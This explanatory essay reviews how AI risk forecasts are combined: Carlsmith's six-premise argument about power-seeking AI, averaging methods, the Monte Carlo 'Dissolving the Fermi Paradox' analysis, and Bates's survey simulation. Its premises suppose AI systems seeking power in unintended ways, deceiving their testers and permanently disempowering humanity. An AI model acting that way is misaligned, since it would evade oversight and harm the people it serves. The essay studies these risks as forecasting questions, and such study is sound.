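# Treating disagreement among AI risk forecasters as parameter uncertainty

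## Chains of premises and ways of averaging forecasts

People who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often split the question into steps. They ask whether anyone will build sufficiently powerful systems, whether those systems will pursue aims that nobody intended, and whether humans could regain control if they did. Informed people give very different probabilities for each step, which raises the question of what to conclude about the risk.

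One way to handle disagreement among forecasters is to average their forecasts into a single figure. Another is to treat the spread of the forecasts as a measure of how uncertain each step in the argument is, and to carry that spread through the calculation. The result is then a range of possible risks, some more likely than others. Alex Bates used the second method in a 2022 essay, which he posted online as Froolow. He surveyed people with an interest in AI risk, mixed their answers, and concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. He took his chain of steps from Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy.

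### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a chain of six premises that must all hold for an existential catastrophe to occur. He loosely defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilization could realistically reach. He used the date 2070 in every premise to keep in mind that many of his readers should live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

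The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. The table gives the premises in plain words with Carlsmith's probabilities. The last column is calculated from those probabilities.

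| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the premises above it hold | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 520 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
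| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 54 |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

Carlsmith bases the first probability on his own forecast of AI progress and invites readers with a different forecast to substitute theirs. He gives the second premise 80 percent because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many tasks that people want AI to do. His remaining doubt is mostly that collections of narrow, specialized systems might be used instead. He finds the third premise harder to judge. It seems very difficult to him to make a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, but the premise only concerns the circumstances a system would actually meet, and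 he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release unless the system successfully deceives its testers. He thinks the earlier premises make the fourth considerably more likely, though smaller failures might come first and prompt people to act. The fifth premise is that the harm would grow from $1 trillion of damage, which he reckons is about six Hurricane Katrinas, to the complete loss of human control.

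Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one claim on the assumption that certain others are true. For two claims A and B the definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

from which it follows that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). A third claim C multiplies the result by P(C | A and B), and so on down the chain. Counting makes the same point. Take 1,000 imagined futures that fit Carlsmith's numbers. APS systems become feasible in 650 of them. Strong incentives exist in 80 percent of those 650, which leaves 520, and each further premise removes its share until 51 remain. The multiplication is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent.

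The premises don't have to be independent of each other. The product is exact for any set of claims, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Forecasters can easily break this condition. Suppose someone who shares all of Carlsmith's views misreads the fourth question and gives the probability that the first four premises are all true, 13.5 percent, instead of the conditional probability, 65 percent. The first three premises then count twice, and the final product drops from 5.1 percent to 1.1 percent.

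Carlsmith himself raises a milder form of this worry: people may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. He also notes that the answer may depend on how many steps the argument happens to have. Someone reluctant to go above 90 percent on any premise can put at most 53 percent on a chain of six and at most 35 percent on a chain of ten. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent, but he concedes that this does little to remove the bias because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. A short chain can also hide how many separate things have to happen.

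The product of the premises' probabilities is a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could occur even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. In a note added in May 2022, he reported that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

### Uncertainty about the numbers and about the model

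Each of the six figures is a single number with no range. Carlsmith calls his estimates unstable, and he tested how much changing them affects the result. The product ranged from about 1 percent with low-end figures for the premises to about 40 percent with high-end ones. Either result is possible without an extreme view on any single premise. Six premises at 46 percent each multiply to about 1 percent, six at 61 percent to about 5 percent, and six at 86 percent to about 40 percent.

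This is parameter uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose form one takes as given. Structural uncertainty is about the form itself, including which steps the model has and how they combine. Carlsmith's work also gives examples of structural uncertainty. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might still seek power. Adjusting the six probabilities cannot account for these routes because the chain does not include them.

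Modelers usually handle parameter uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They replace each point estimate with a probability distribution, which states what values the number might take and how likely each one is. A computer then draws a random value from each of the six premises' distributions and multiplies the values to get an overall probability of catastrophe. Repeating this several thousand times produces a risk distribution, which describes how plausible different levels of risk are, given the inputs.

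To illustrate the method, suppose each of six premises has a probability of either 46 or 86 percent, decided by a separate coin toss. There are 64 equally likely combinations. The product ranges from about 1 percent, when all six premises are low, to about 40 percent, when all six are high, but each of these extremes occurs in only one combination. In 50 of the 64, two to four premises are low and the product is between about 3 and 12 percent.

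Carlsmith found a similar narrowing when he sampled from distributions, and he warned that the sampling misses certain correlations. Those correlations matter because if a single coin decided all six premises, perhaps because one general view of human competence shaped every answer, the product would be 1 percent half the time and 40 percent the other half.

Carlsmith based the distribution for each premise on his own high and low guesses, which express individual uncertainty, or how unsure one person is. Bates drew on the answers of many people. The spread between different people's estimates of the same thing is disagreement, not individual uncertainty, but a simulation can use either as input.

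### Three averages

Anyone who wants a single figure from a survey or a simulation has to choose an average. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number. The median is the middle value when the forecasts are sorted, so in a risk distribution, half of the simulated risks lie below it.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p), so a forecast of 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. One converts all n forecasts to odds, multiplies the odds and takes the nth root. If the result is G, the pooled probability is G/(1 + G). Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

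For three forecasts of 1, 10 and 50 percent, the arithmetic mean is 20.3 percent and the median is 10 percent. The geometric mean of the odds (1/99, 1/9 and 1) is the cube root of 1/891, or about 0.104, which converts to a probability of 0.104/1.104, or 9.4 percent.

Using odds avoids an inconsistency that arises when averaging the raw probabilities geometrically. The geometric mean of the three probabilities that the event happens is 7.9 percent, while the geometric mean of the probabilities that it does not happen (99, 90 and 50 percent) is 76.4 percent. The two add up to only about 84 percent, but they should total 100 percent. Scaling them up to that total gives 9.4 percent for the event, the same answer as the odds.

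Changing one forecast at a time shows how differently the averages respond:

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

Changing the lowest forecast from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 barely changes the arithmetic mean, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds to less than a quarter of its previous value. A forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero unless another forecaster gives a probability of one, so anyone who uses this method must first decide how to handle zeros. The median stays the same in both cases, which is a strength if the extreme forecasts are mistakes and a weakness if they reflect real knowledge.

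The arithmetic mean is correct when the forecasts correspond to equally likely possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Suppose three urns hold 100 balls each, of which 1, 10 and 50 are red, and someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it. Each of the 300 balls is equally likely to be drawn, and 61 are red, so the chance of red is 20.3 percent. If one urn were more likely to be picked than the others, a weighted mean would be correct instead. The same reasoning applies to forecasts from several models with mutually exclusive assumptions, provided that one of the models must be correct.

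The geometric mean of odds is usually defended for a group of equally well informed forecasters who have each weighed the available evidence and reached an overall view. Their forecasts are several readings of one situation, and there is no reason to suppose that any one of them is exactly right. One argument for the geometric mean in this setting is that, when new evidence arrives and the forecasters agree on its strength, pooling before or after the update gives the same result. Bayes' rule revises a probability by multiplying the old odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the three forecasters learn something that they all agree is four times likelier if the event is going to happen. Their forecasts move from 1, 10 and 50 percent to 3.9, 30.8 and 80 percent. The geometric mean of odds of the new forecasts is 29.4 percent. Updating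 the old pooled figure of 9.4 percent also gives 29.4 percent, so the group behaves like a single consistent reasoner. The order does matter for the arithmetic mean, since averaging the new forecasts gives 38.2 percent and updating the old average gives 50.5 percent.

Some people reject the geometric mean even for pooling experts' forecasts. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another and does not know which to trust. It argues for averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5 percent, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 percent.

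A fair reply to the argument from new evidence is that the evidence should change how much we trust each forecaster, as well as how likely we think the event is. The forecaster who said 50 percent had given the evidence a higher probability of appearing than the forecaster who said 1 percent. If exactly one of the three is right, their weights should therefore shift from a third each to about 21, 27 and 52 percent for the low, middle and high forecaster. The weighted average of the new forecasts is then 50.5 percent, and the inconsistency disappears.

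The arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds do not account for how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose two people both start at 50 percent, and each then finds something that moves them to 80 percent. If they found the same thing, the pooled forecast should be 80 percent. If they found two independent pieces of evidence, the first should raise the odds from 1 to 4 and the second from 4 to 16, which is a probability of 94 percent. All three averages give 80 percent in both cases.

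## The Fermi paradox analysis that supplied the method

Bates borrowed his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to know whether we should be surprised to see no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth.

The puzzle takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where the aliens were. The Milky Way has more than a hundred billion stars. If even a tiny share of them gave rise to a technological civilization, there should be many, and we might expect at least one to have visited us, sent a signal or changed its surroundings in a way we could see. Astronomers have found no sign of one. Some people suggest that civilizations hide, or that they destroy themselves before they can travel between stars. Sandberg and colleagues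 object that any such mechanism would have to work almost without exception, because if 99 percent of 10,000 civilizations destroyed themselves, 100 would still be left.

### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake proposed a way of estimating the number of civilizations in 1961. His equation multiplies seven factors:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the expected number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect. The first six factors give the number of such civilizations that appear each year, and L is how long each one lasts. If one appears every year and each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist at any time. The last column of the table gives the ranges that Sandberg and colleagues chose for their version of the calculation.

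| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed in the galaxy per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Fraction of habitable planets where life starts | Almost 0 to 1 |
| fi | Fraction of planets with life where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Fraction of intelligent civilizations that we could detect | 0.01 to 1 |
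| L | Years for which a civilization remains detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Astronomers have a reasonable idea of how many stars form and how many have planets. They know much less about how often life starts, how often it becomes intelligent and how long civilizations last. Even so, most people who use the Drake equation enter a point estimate for every factor. Their published values of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

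### A toy example with nine factors

Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show the problem with point estimates. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising around any given star is the product of nine factors. We know only that each factor is between 0 and 0.2, with every value in that range equally plausible, and that learning one factor would tell us nothing about the others.

Someone working with point estimates would set each factor to its middle value, 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations. The chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Anyone who trusted this calculation would find it paradoxical that we see no other civilizations.

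A Monte Carlo simulation over the nine ranges gives a very different answer, a 21.45 percent chance of an empty galaxy when averaged over many draws.

Both calculations give an expected number of 100 civilizations, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. But the draws vary widely. The highest possible value of N is 51,200, while half of the draws give a value below about 9, and about a quarter give a value below 1. A few small factors are enough to make the result low. If three of the nine factors are 0.01 and the other six are 0.1, the expected number of civilizations falls from 100 to 0.1.

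### Why a high average can coexist with an empty galaxy

If we expect N civilizations in a galaxy of M stars, the chance that the galaxy is empty is about exp(−N), which is the constant e (roughly 2.718) raised to the power −N. Each star has a chance of N/M of producing a civilization, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − N/M) raised to the power M. The natural logarithm of 1 − x is approximately −x when x is small, so the logarithm of this chance is about M × (−N/M), or −N. The chance of an empty galaxy is therefore about 90 percent when N is 0.1, 37 percent when N is 1, and 0.7 percent when N is 5.

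This formula assumes that we know N. If we don't, we have to work out exp(−N) for every possible value and average the results, weighting each by how plausible that value of N is:

P(no civilizations) = ∫ exp(−N) p(N) dN,

where p(N) is the probability density of N. The mistake is to average N first and put the average into the formula. Large values of N dominate the average of N, but they have almost no effect on the average of exp(−N), which is practically zero whether N is 50 or 50 billion. Values of N well below 1 have the opposite effect, adding almost nothing to the average of N and almost their full weight to the chance of an empty galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues therefore treat the probability that N is below 1 as the probability that we are alone in the galaxy. They checked this shortcut in one of their analyses and found that it made a difference of only about 1 percent.

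Scott Alexander gave a simpler illustration in *SSC Journal Club* (2018), his review of the paper on Slate Star Codex. Suppose God flipped a coin and made ten billion alien civilizations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average is five billion. Putting that average into the formula gives the chance of no aliens as exp(−5,000,000,000), a decimal that starts with more than two billion zeros. But the actual chance is one half, and someone who sees no aliens can conclude that the coin landed tails.

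### Published estimates and the authors' own ranges

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues needed a distribution for each factor, and they tried two ways of getting one.

They began with the dozens of published calculations of N. They pooled the estimates of each factor separately, drew one at random from each pool and multiplied the seven together. One draw might combine one scientist's estimate of how often life starts with another's estimate of how long civilizations last. They called each result a synthetic point estimate, a term Bates later used for his own results. The synthetic estimates of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30 percent of them were below 1.

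Sandberg's question-and-answer page, also titled *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, explains that past estimates tend to put N near either 1 or L, and that people may unconsciously choose their seven numbers to get one of these results. The random draws mix the numbers to break up that pattern. The low results, however, come mainly from five very low published values for fl, the fraction of habitable planets where life starts. These five lie between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁵, while all the others lie between 0.001 and 1. A value of 10⁻³⁰ would make N far lower than any of the published totals, even with high values for every other factor. The pools must therefore include some opinions about fl that the published totals don't reflect.

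For the other analysis, the authors set the ranges from their own reading of the science. For every factor except fl, they used a log-uniform distribution, which makes each tenfold step equally likely. For example, a civilization is as likely to last between 100 and 1,000 years as between 1 billion and 10 billion.

They handled fl by imagining that life starts at random in some suitable material, at a rate λ per unit of volume and time. A planet with a volume V of this material, available for a time t, has λVt expected origins of life. By the same reasoning as before, the chance of at least one origin is

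fl = 1 − exp(−λVt).

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the uncertainty about the time t at about three orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) and the uncertainty about the volume V at 20 or more, since life might be able to start throughout an ocean or only in a thin film near a source of heat. The uncertainty about the rate λ is even larger. If life had to wait for a long chain of molecules to assemble by chance, each extra link could multiply the waiting time, so a modest uncertainty about the chain's length becomes an enormous uncertainty about the rate. The paper uses a bell curve for the logarithm of λVt, with a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

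This makes the model behave much like Alexander's coin. In about half of the draws, life starts on nearly every habitable planet, and N is typically in the thousands. In most of the remaining draws, life starts almost nowhere.

| Result | Published estimates, recombined | Authors' own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Probability that we are alone in the galaxy (N below 1) | 30% | 52% |
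| Probability that we are alone in the observable universe (N below 10⁻¹⁰) | 10% | 38% |

The last row uses a much lower threshold because the observable universe has so many galaxies. We should expect no civilizations in any of them only if N is below about one in ten billion.

The authors base their conclusion on their own ranges because, as Sandberg explains on his page, the published estimates have two faults. They are probably too optimistic, since skeptics write fewer papers on the subject, and they cover a much narrower range than the science can justify. He describes the recombined estimates as a record of what people who have studied the question believe, and uses them to show that even a literature with these faults leaves a substantial chance that we are alone. This use is reasonable, although the 30 percent is uncertain. When the authors tested how much it depended on which estimates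 happened to be in the collection, they got an interval of 27 to 52 percent.

These figures describe what we should have expected before looking at the sky. The authors then updated the distribution based on their own ranges to account for the lack of any sign of aliens. Finding nothing around 1,000 stars raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52 to 53 percent. The absence of any settlement by an interstellar civilization raises it to 99.6 percent, assuming that a civilization capable of spreading would have filled the galaxy long ago. Both updates lower the estimate of fl far more than that of L, because fl was much more uncertain beforehand. The authors conclude that the lack of any sign of aliens is only weak evidence that civilizations tend to be short-lived.

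### Criticism of the paper

The argument for averaging exp(−N) is sound. The criticisms are about the inputs to the calculation and whether the Drake equation is the right model.

The choice of range for fl matters most. Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to its most optimistic published value and still got a 41 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They take this as evidence that the result is robust, but it also means that one very uncertain judgment can produce most of the effect. A fraction can't be higher than 1 but can be arbitrarily small, such as 10⁻⁵⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so greater uncertainty about fl usually raises the estimated chance of an empty galaxy.

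Lumina, a company that makes modeling software, rebuilt the calculation and judged the range for fl implausibly wide. Its version gave a 48 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, rather than 52 percent, probably because Lumina measured the spread of 50 in natural logarithms, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude. The chance was 17 percent with fl fixed at 16 percent, and 23 percent with a distribution for fl concentrated on low but not extreme values. When Lumina used separate, very wide ranges for λ, V and t, it rose to 84 percent. An empty galaxy is unsurprising in all these versions, but the results clearly vary too much for 52 percent to be reliable.

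The result for the observable universe is more fragile. If the other six factors all take the lowest values in their ranges, their product is 1 in 100,000. With fl at 16 percent, N therefore stays far above one in ten billion, and the 38 percent chance that we are alone in the universe drops to zero.

In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) object that the calculation doesn't account for our own civilization. Many of the simulated values of N are so low that we wouldn't expect even one civilization in the observable universe. Baak and Snoek rejected every value that gave less than about a 5 percent chance of at least one civilization there. In their reconstruction of the model, this reduced the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 48 to 32 percent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26 to 2.4 percent.

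Whether this correction is legitimate depends on an old dispute. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that our existence is not evidence of how common life is, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life started. Baak and Snoek reply that when a coin has landed heads many times in a row, we judge whether it is fair by asking how likely that run was beforehand, even though we already know the result. The analogy is imperfect because someone could have seen the coin land tails, but nobody could have observed a universe without observers. Even if Baak and Snoek are right, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is still about one in three, high enough to make its silence unsurprising.

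Zubrin (2018), in *Mistakes in the Drake Equation*, criticizes the equation for leaving out the possibility that life moves between stars. This is structural uncertainty, because the equation has no term for life that arrives from elsewhere. Sandberg and colleagues considered such transfers as a possible source of correlation between the factors and found that the effect was modest. That reply is convincing if transfers are rare or reach only a few neighboring planets. If transfers are easy, the fact that Earth has life makes it likely that many other planets in the galaxy have it too, however rarely life starts from scratch, and a very low fl is no longer plausible. Other additions to the equation matter much less. Counting habitable moons might multiply N by ten or a hundred, but Sandberg and colleagues found that even raising the rate at which life starts by ten orders of magnitude made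 little difference.

The equation also leaves out distance and timing. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) models each habitable planet as moving at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a civilization that sends signals. It then calculates the chance that a signal from at least one planet within range would have reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which we could have picked it up. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was below 42 percent, even with plenty of habitable planets. It was below 6 percent if life elsewhere typically takes as long as it did on Earth, about 4.5 billion years, to produce a civilization that sends signals. On this account, we should expect silence even if other civilizations exist. But the model only covers signals with a limited range, so it doesn't explain why no older civilization has spread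 across the galaxy and reached us.

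## The survey and simulation that gave 1.6 percent

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates applied to AI risk the method Sandberg and colleagues had used to recombine estimates. He wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It gave 3 percent as an example of an estimate low enough to make it change direction, and Bates used that figure as his threshold for a low-risk world.

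He first needed a chain of premises, so he searched the archives of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), two discussion sites whose users often write about AI risk, for any model that laid out the steps to a catastrophe and put a probability on each. He found only one chain, Carlsmith's, but eleven sets of probabilities for it. One set was Carlsmith's own, and the other ten came from people who had reviewed his work.

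For his main analysis, Bates ran his own survey instead of using those numbers, because the Future Fund had asked a different question. Carlsmith had asked about a catastrophe before 2070 and had left open whether anyone would build the necessary systems by then. The fund told entrants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and it set no deadline for the catastrophe. It also distinguished between an AI that escapes human control and an AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

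### The respondents and the six questions

In October 2022 he posted a call for respondents, *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, under his forum name Froolow. The survey took about ten minutes. He recruited through LessWrong, the EA Forum and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. He had also meant to include the AI Alignment Forum, a site for more technical work, but misread his notes and left it out. Forty-two people responded, and 14 of them described themselves as full or marginal experts.

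The six questions follow Carlsmith's chain with two changes. Bates dropped the first premise, that building the systems becomes possible and affordable, because he assumed that someone invents AGI. He added a question about deliberate misuse. In the table, an "aligned" system is one that pursues the aims its designers intended. Each probability is conditional on the statements above it being true.

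| Statement, assuming AGI exists | Carlsmith's premise | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 2 | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 2. At first, aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 3 | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| 3. Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | None | 62.5% | 69.3% |
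| 4. AGI meets "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 4 | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| 5. This grows until AGI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 5 | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 6 | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six answers | | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, as respondents stated it directly | | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The third question limits what the final figure covers. The pooled answer of 62.5 percent leaves a 37.5 percent chance that someone orders an AGI to do something catastrophic. Bates treats those futures as having no out-of-control AI, although many could be just as bad. The chain arguably did not need this step, since Carlsmith's fourth premise already concerns power-seeking that nobody intended.

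### How Bates pooled the answers

The percentages in the table are geometric means of odds, converted back into probabilities. Bates preferred this average because answers of 99 percent and 99.99 percent have nearly the same effect on an arithmetic mean.

Answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent don't have usable odds, so Bates changed them to 1 and 99 percent. He argued that people who wrote 0 or 100 must have meant "almost certain," and he offered to bet $1 at a billion to one against anyone who disagreed. He left all other answers alone, so someone who wrote 99.9 percent counts as more certain than someone who wrote 100 percent, which Bates concedes is inelegant.

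If he had replaced the zeros with 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, each simulated forecaster who received one of those answers would have had a tenth of the risk. That would have lowered the geometric mean of odds but barely changed the arithmetic mean. The number of low-risk worlds would have stayed the same, because a single answer of 1 percent already keeps the product at or below 1 percent.

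Experts were more worried than the group as a whole, mostly because of the fifth question. They put 75.9 percent on AGI going on to disempower humanity. The whole group, which includes the experts, put 57.0 percent on it, so the other 28 respondents must have been lower still, at about 46 percent if everyone answered. Putting the experts' fifth answer into the full group's chain raises the product from 18.7 to 24.9 percent, a little over half of the way to the experts' 29.6 percent. Most of the remaining difference comes from the misuse question, so Bates overstates the effect of the fifth question by attributing almost all of the difference in overall risk to it.

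He suspects that experts are more worried because people who find AI alarming are more likely to spend years studying it. He based his main analysis on all 42 respondents because he saw no objective definition of an expert, and because the full group's answers were closer to the Future Fund's estimate. The second reason is weak, since the exercise was meant to test that estimate.

In the last two rows of the table, respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk are close to the products of the pooled answers, so Bates judged the answers to be consistent. But this comparison is between group averages, so it can't establish that any one person's six answers multiply to the overall risk that person stated.

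### Flaws in the survey

Bates had no professional experience of designing surveys, and he lists several mistakes. The most serious, in his view, was that he never told respondents how to treat other existential catastrophes. Some allowed for the chance that, say, a pandemic would end civilization first, while others assumed that nothing else would go wrong. He thinks this made the answers slightly too high on average.

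Some questions were also ambiguous, and respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. Bates deliberately allowed only one number per question because he planned to generate the distributions himself, but some people told him that one number couldn't represent their view. For instance, a person might think that a probability is either very high or very low, and unlikely to be in between.

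He also didn't tell people to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, although the contest required that assumption. Seven respondents expected it later and three expected it in 2070 exactly. He kept all ten because their answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's, though with only seven to ten people in the group, he could have detected only a large difference. About a third of respondents typed their percentages in the wrong format, and he used a validation question to find and correct these errors.

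Thomas Kwa, who took the survey, described a problem with the fifth question in a comment under Froolow's call for respondents. He had answered 70 percent, although he put more than 80 percent on a sufficiently capable misaligned AI disempowering humanity. He gave the lower number because the first AGI deployed might not be that capable, and more powerful systems might follow days or years later. Someone with the same views who read the question as about any AGI could have answered 80 percent. Some of the spread in the answers therefore probably comes from the wording, but the simulation treats all of it as uncertainty about AI.

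### How to build a synthetic forecaster

Bates built synthetic forecasters, which are invented respondents, in the same way that Sandberg and colleagues recombined the published Drake estimates. For each one, he drew a random answer to each of the six questions, ignoring who had supplied the others, and multiplied the six answers. He did this 5,000 times. The 42 answers to each question allow about 5.5 billion combinations, only 42 of which reproduce a real person's complete set of answers. About 69 percent of runs combine answers from six different people, and nearly all of the others use one or more people twice.

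To explain why the results are so low, Bates looks at the fifth question, where the most common answer was around 60 percent. Suppose all six questions had this pattern of answers. Six draws of 60 percent would multiply to 4.7 percent. High and low draws nearly cancel out, leaving the result near that figure, only when the differences between them are small. For example, three draws of 50, 60 and 70 percent multiply to 21.0 percent, close to the 21.6 percent from three draws of 60 percent.

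Large differences don't cancel. Take four draws of 60 percent and one of 10 percent:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.013

The draws for the first five questions multiply to a risk of 1.3 percent, well below the 4.7 percent that six ordinary draws would give. The sixth draw can be at most 100 percent, which would leave the risk at 1.3 percent. It would have to be 360 percent to raise the risk to 4.7 percent.

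A probability can't exceed 100 percent, so replacing a draw of 60 percent with a higher one multiplies the result by at most 1.67. Replacing it with 10 percent divides the result by six, and replacing it with 1 percent divides it by 60. The other draws in a run can't make up for a low one, although runs with six high draws can still raise the arithmetic mean of all the runs.

A few low answers are enough to have this effect. Bates counted ten respondents who gave at least one answer below 10 percent. Together they gave 19 such answers, about 7.5 percent of the total, but each synthetic forecaster draws six answers. If the low answers were spread evenly over the questions, about 38 percent of synthetic forecasters would have at least one, and an uneven spread would make the share slightly larger.

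### Results of the 5,000 runs

| Result | All respondents |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Share of runs below 3% | About half |
| Share of runs at 50% or more | About 5% |

The 1.6 percent in the title of the summary statistics is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts. Bates got 23.2 percent when he applied the same kind of average to the respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk. He had to approximate the 1.6 percent because his computer couldn't take the 5,000th root of the product of the odds. Multiplying 5,000 odds of about 0.016 gives a decimal with almost 9,000 zeros after the point, which is too small for a spreadsheet to store. Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids the problem, but Bates says his approximation is close enough.

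Bates puts more weight on the share of low-risk worlds. His text places about 38 percent of runs in the lowest band of risk and about 13 percent between that band and 3 percent, so about 51 percent fall below 3 percent. Commenters who read the figures from his chart instead reported 33.2 percent of runs below 1 percent, 13.04 percent between 3 and 7 percent, and 7.6 percent above 35 percent. On those figures, about 17 percent of runs would have to lie between 1 and 3 percent for half of all runs to fall below 3 percent. The text and chart may come from different runs of the model, or Bates may have misread one of the bands.

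The discrepancy matters because the margin is small. With 5,000 runs, a share near one half has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so 51 percent is not clearly more than 50. More runs would shrink that error, but not the much larger uncertainty from having only 42 respondents. "About half" describes the result better than "more likely than not," which is a little too strong.

If 51 percent of runs have a risk below 3 percent, those runs contribute at most 1.5 percentage points to the arithmetic mean of 9.65 percent, so the other 49 percent must average between about 17 and 20 percent. Bates acknowledges that a pessimist could emphasize the high-risk half, since anyone who learned that we don't live in a low-risk world should become much more worried.

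He also compared the low-risk runs with the dangerous ones, which he defined as those above 35 percent, to find which questions best separate the two. He reports that a draw of 20 percent or less on the second question, about the difficulty of alignment, almost never occurs in a dangerous run. This follows from arithmetic, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so every answer in a dangerous run must be above 35 percent. Six equal answers would each have to be about 84 percent to give a product of 35 percent.

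The third question, on misuse, and the fifth, on disempowerment, were the most informative in this comparison. Low-risk runs often had a draw below about 60 percent on misuse or below about 50 percent on disempowerment. Bates focuses on disempowerment because, as he points out, a world where people deliberately use AI to end humanity is not safe. Yet the simulation counts many such worlds as low-risk. For example, a synthetic forecaster might have the pooled answer to every other question but only 5 percent on the third, which means a 95 percent chance that someone gives AGI a catastrophic task. The product of the answers is then 1.5 percent, so the run counts as low-risk.

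### Experts, Carlsmith's reviewers and tiny changes

Bates repeated the simulation with only the 14 experts' answers. The distribution was flatter than the one in the main analysis and had a higher geometric mean of odds. Between 35 and 40 percent of runs gave results below 3 percent.

Bates then used the numbers from Carlsmith and the ten reviewers, adjusted to match the Future Fund's question. He set the probability that someone invents AGI to 100 percent and multiplied the odds of every other answer by 1.5. An answer of 40 percent, for example, has odds of 2 to 3, which become 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Doing this to Carlsmith's numbers raises his overall risk estimate from about 5 percent to 15.2 percent, close to the fund's figure. Bates admits that his only justification for the adjustment is that it produces roughly the right total. Again, 35 to 40 percent of the simulated risks were below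 3 percent, and the geometric mean of odds was between those of the main and expert-only runs.

Bates treats these two analyses as support for his argument because both distributions still contain many low-risk worlds. They support that general pattern but not his headline claim, because in both the risk is more likely than not to be above 3 percent. Whether low-risk worlds are in the majority depends on whose answers go into the simulation.

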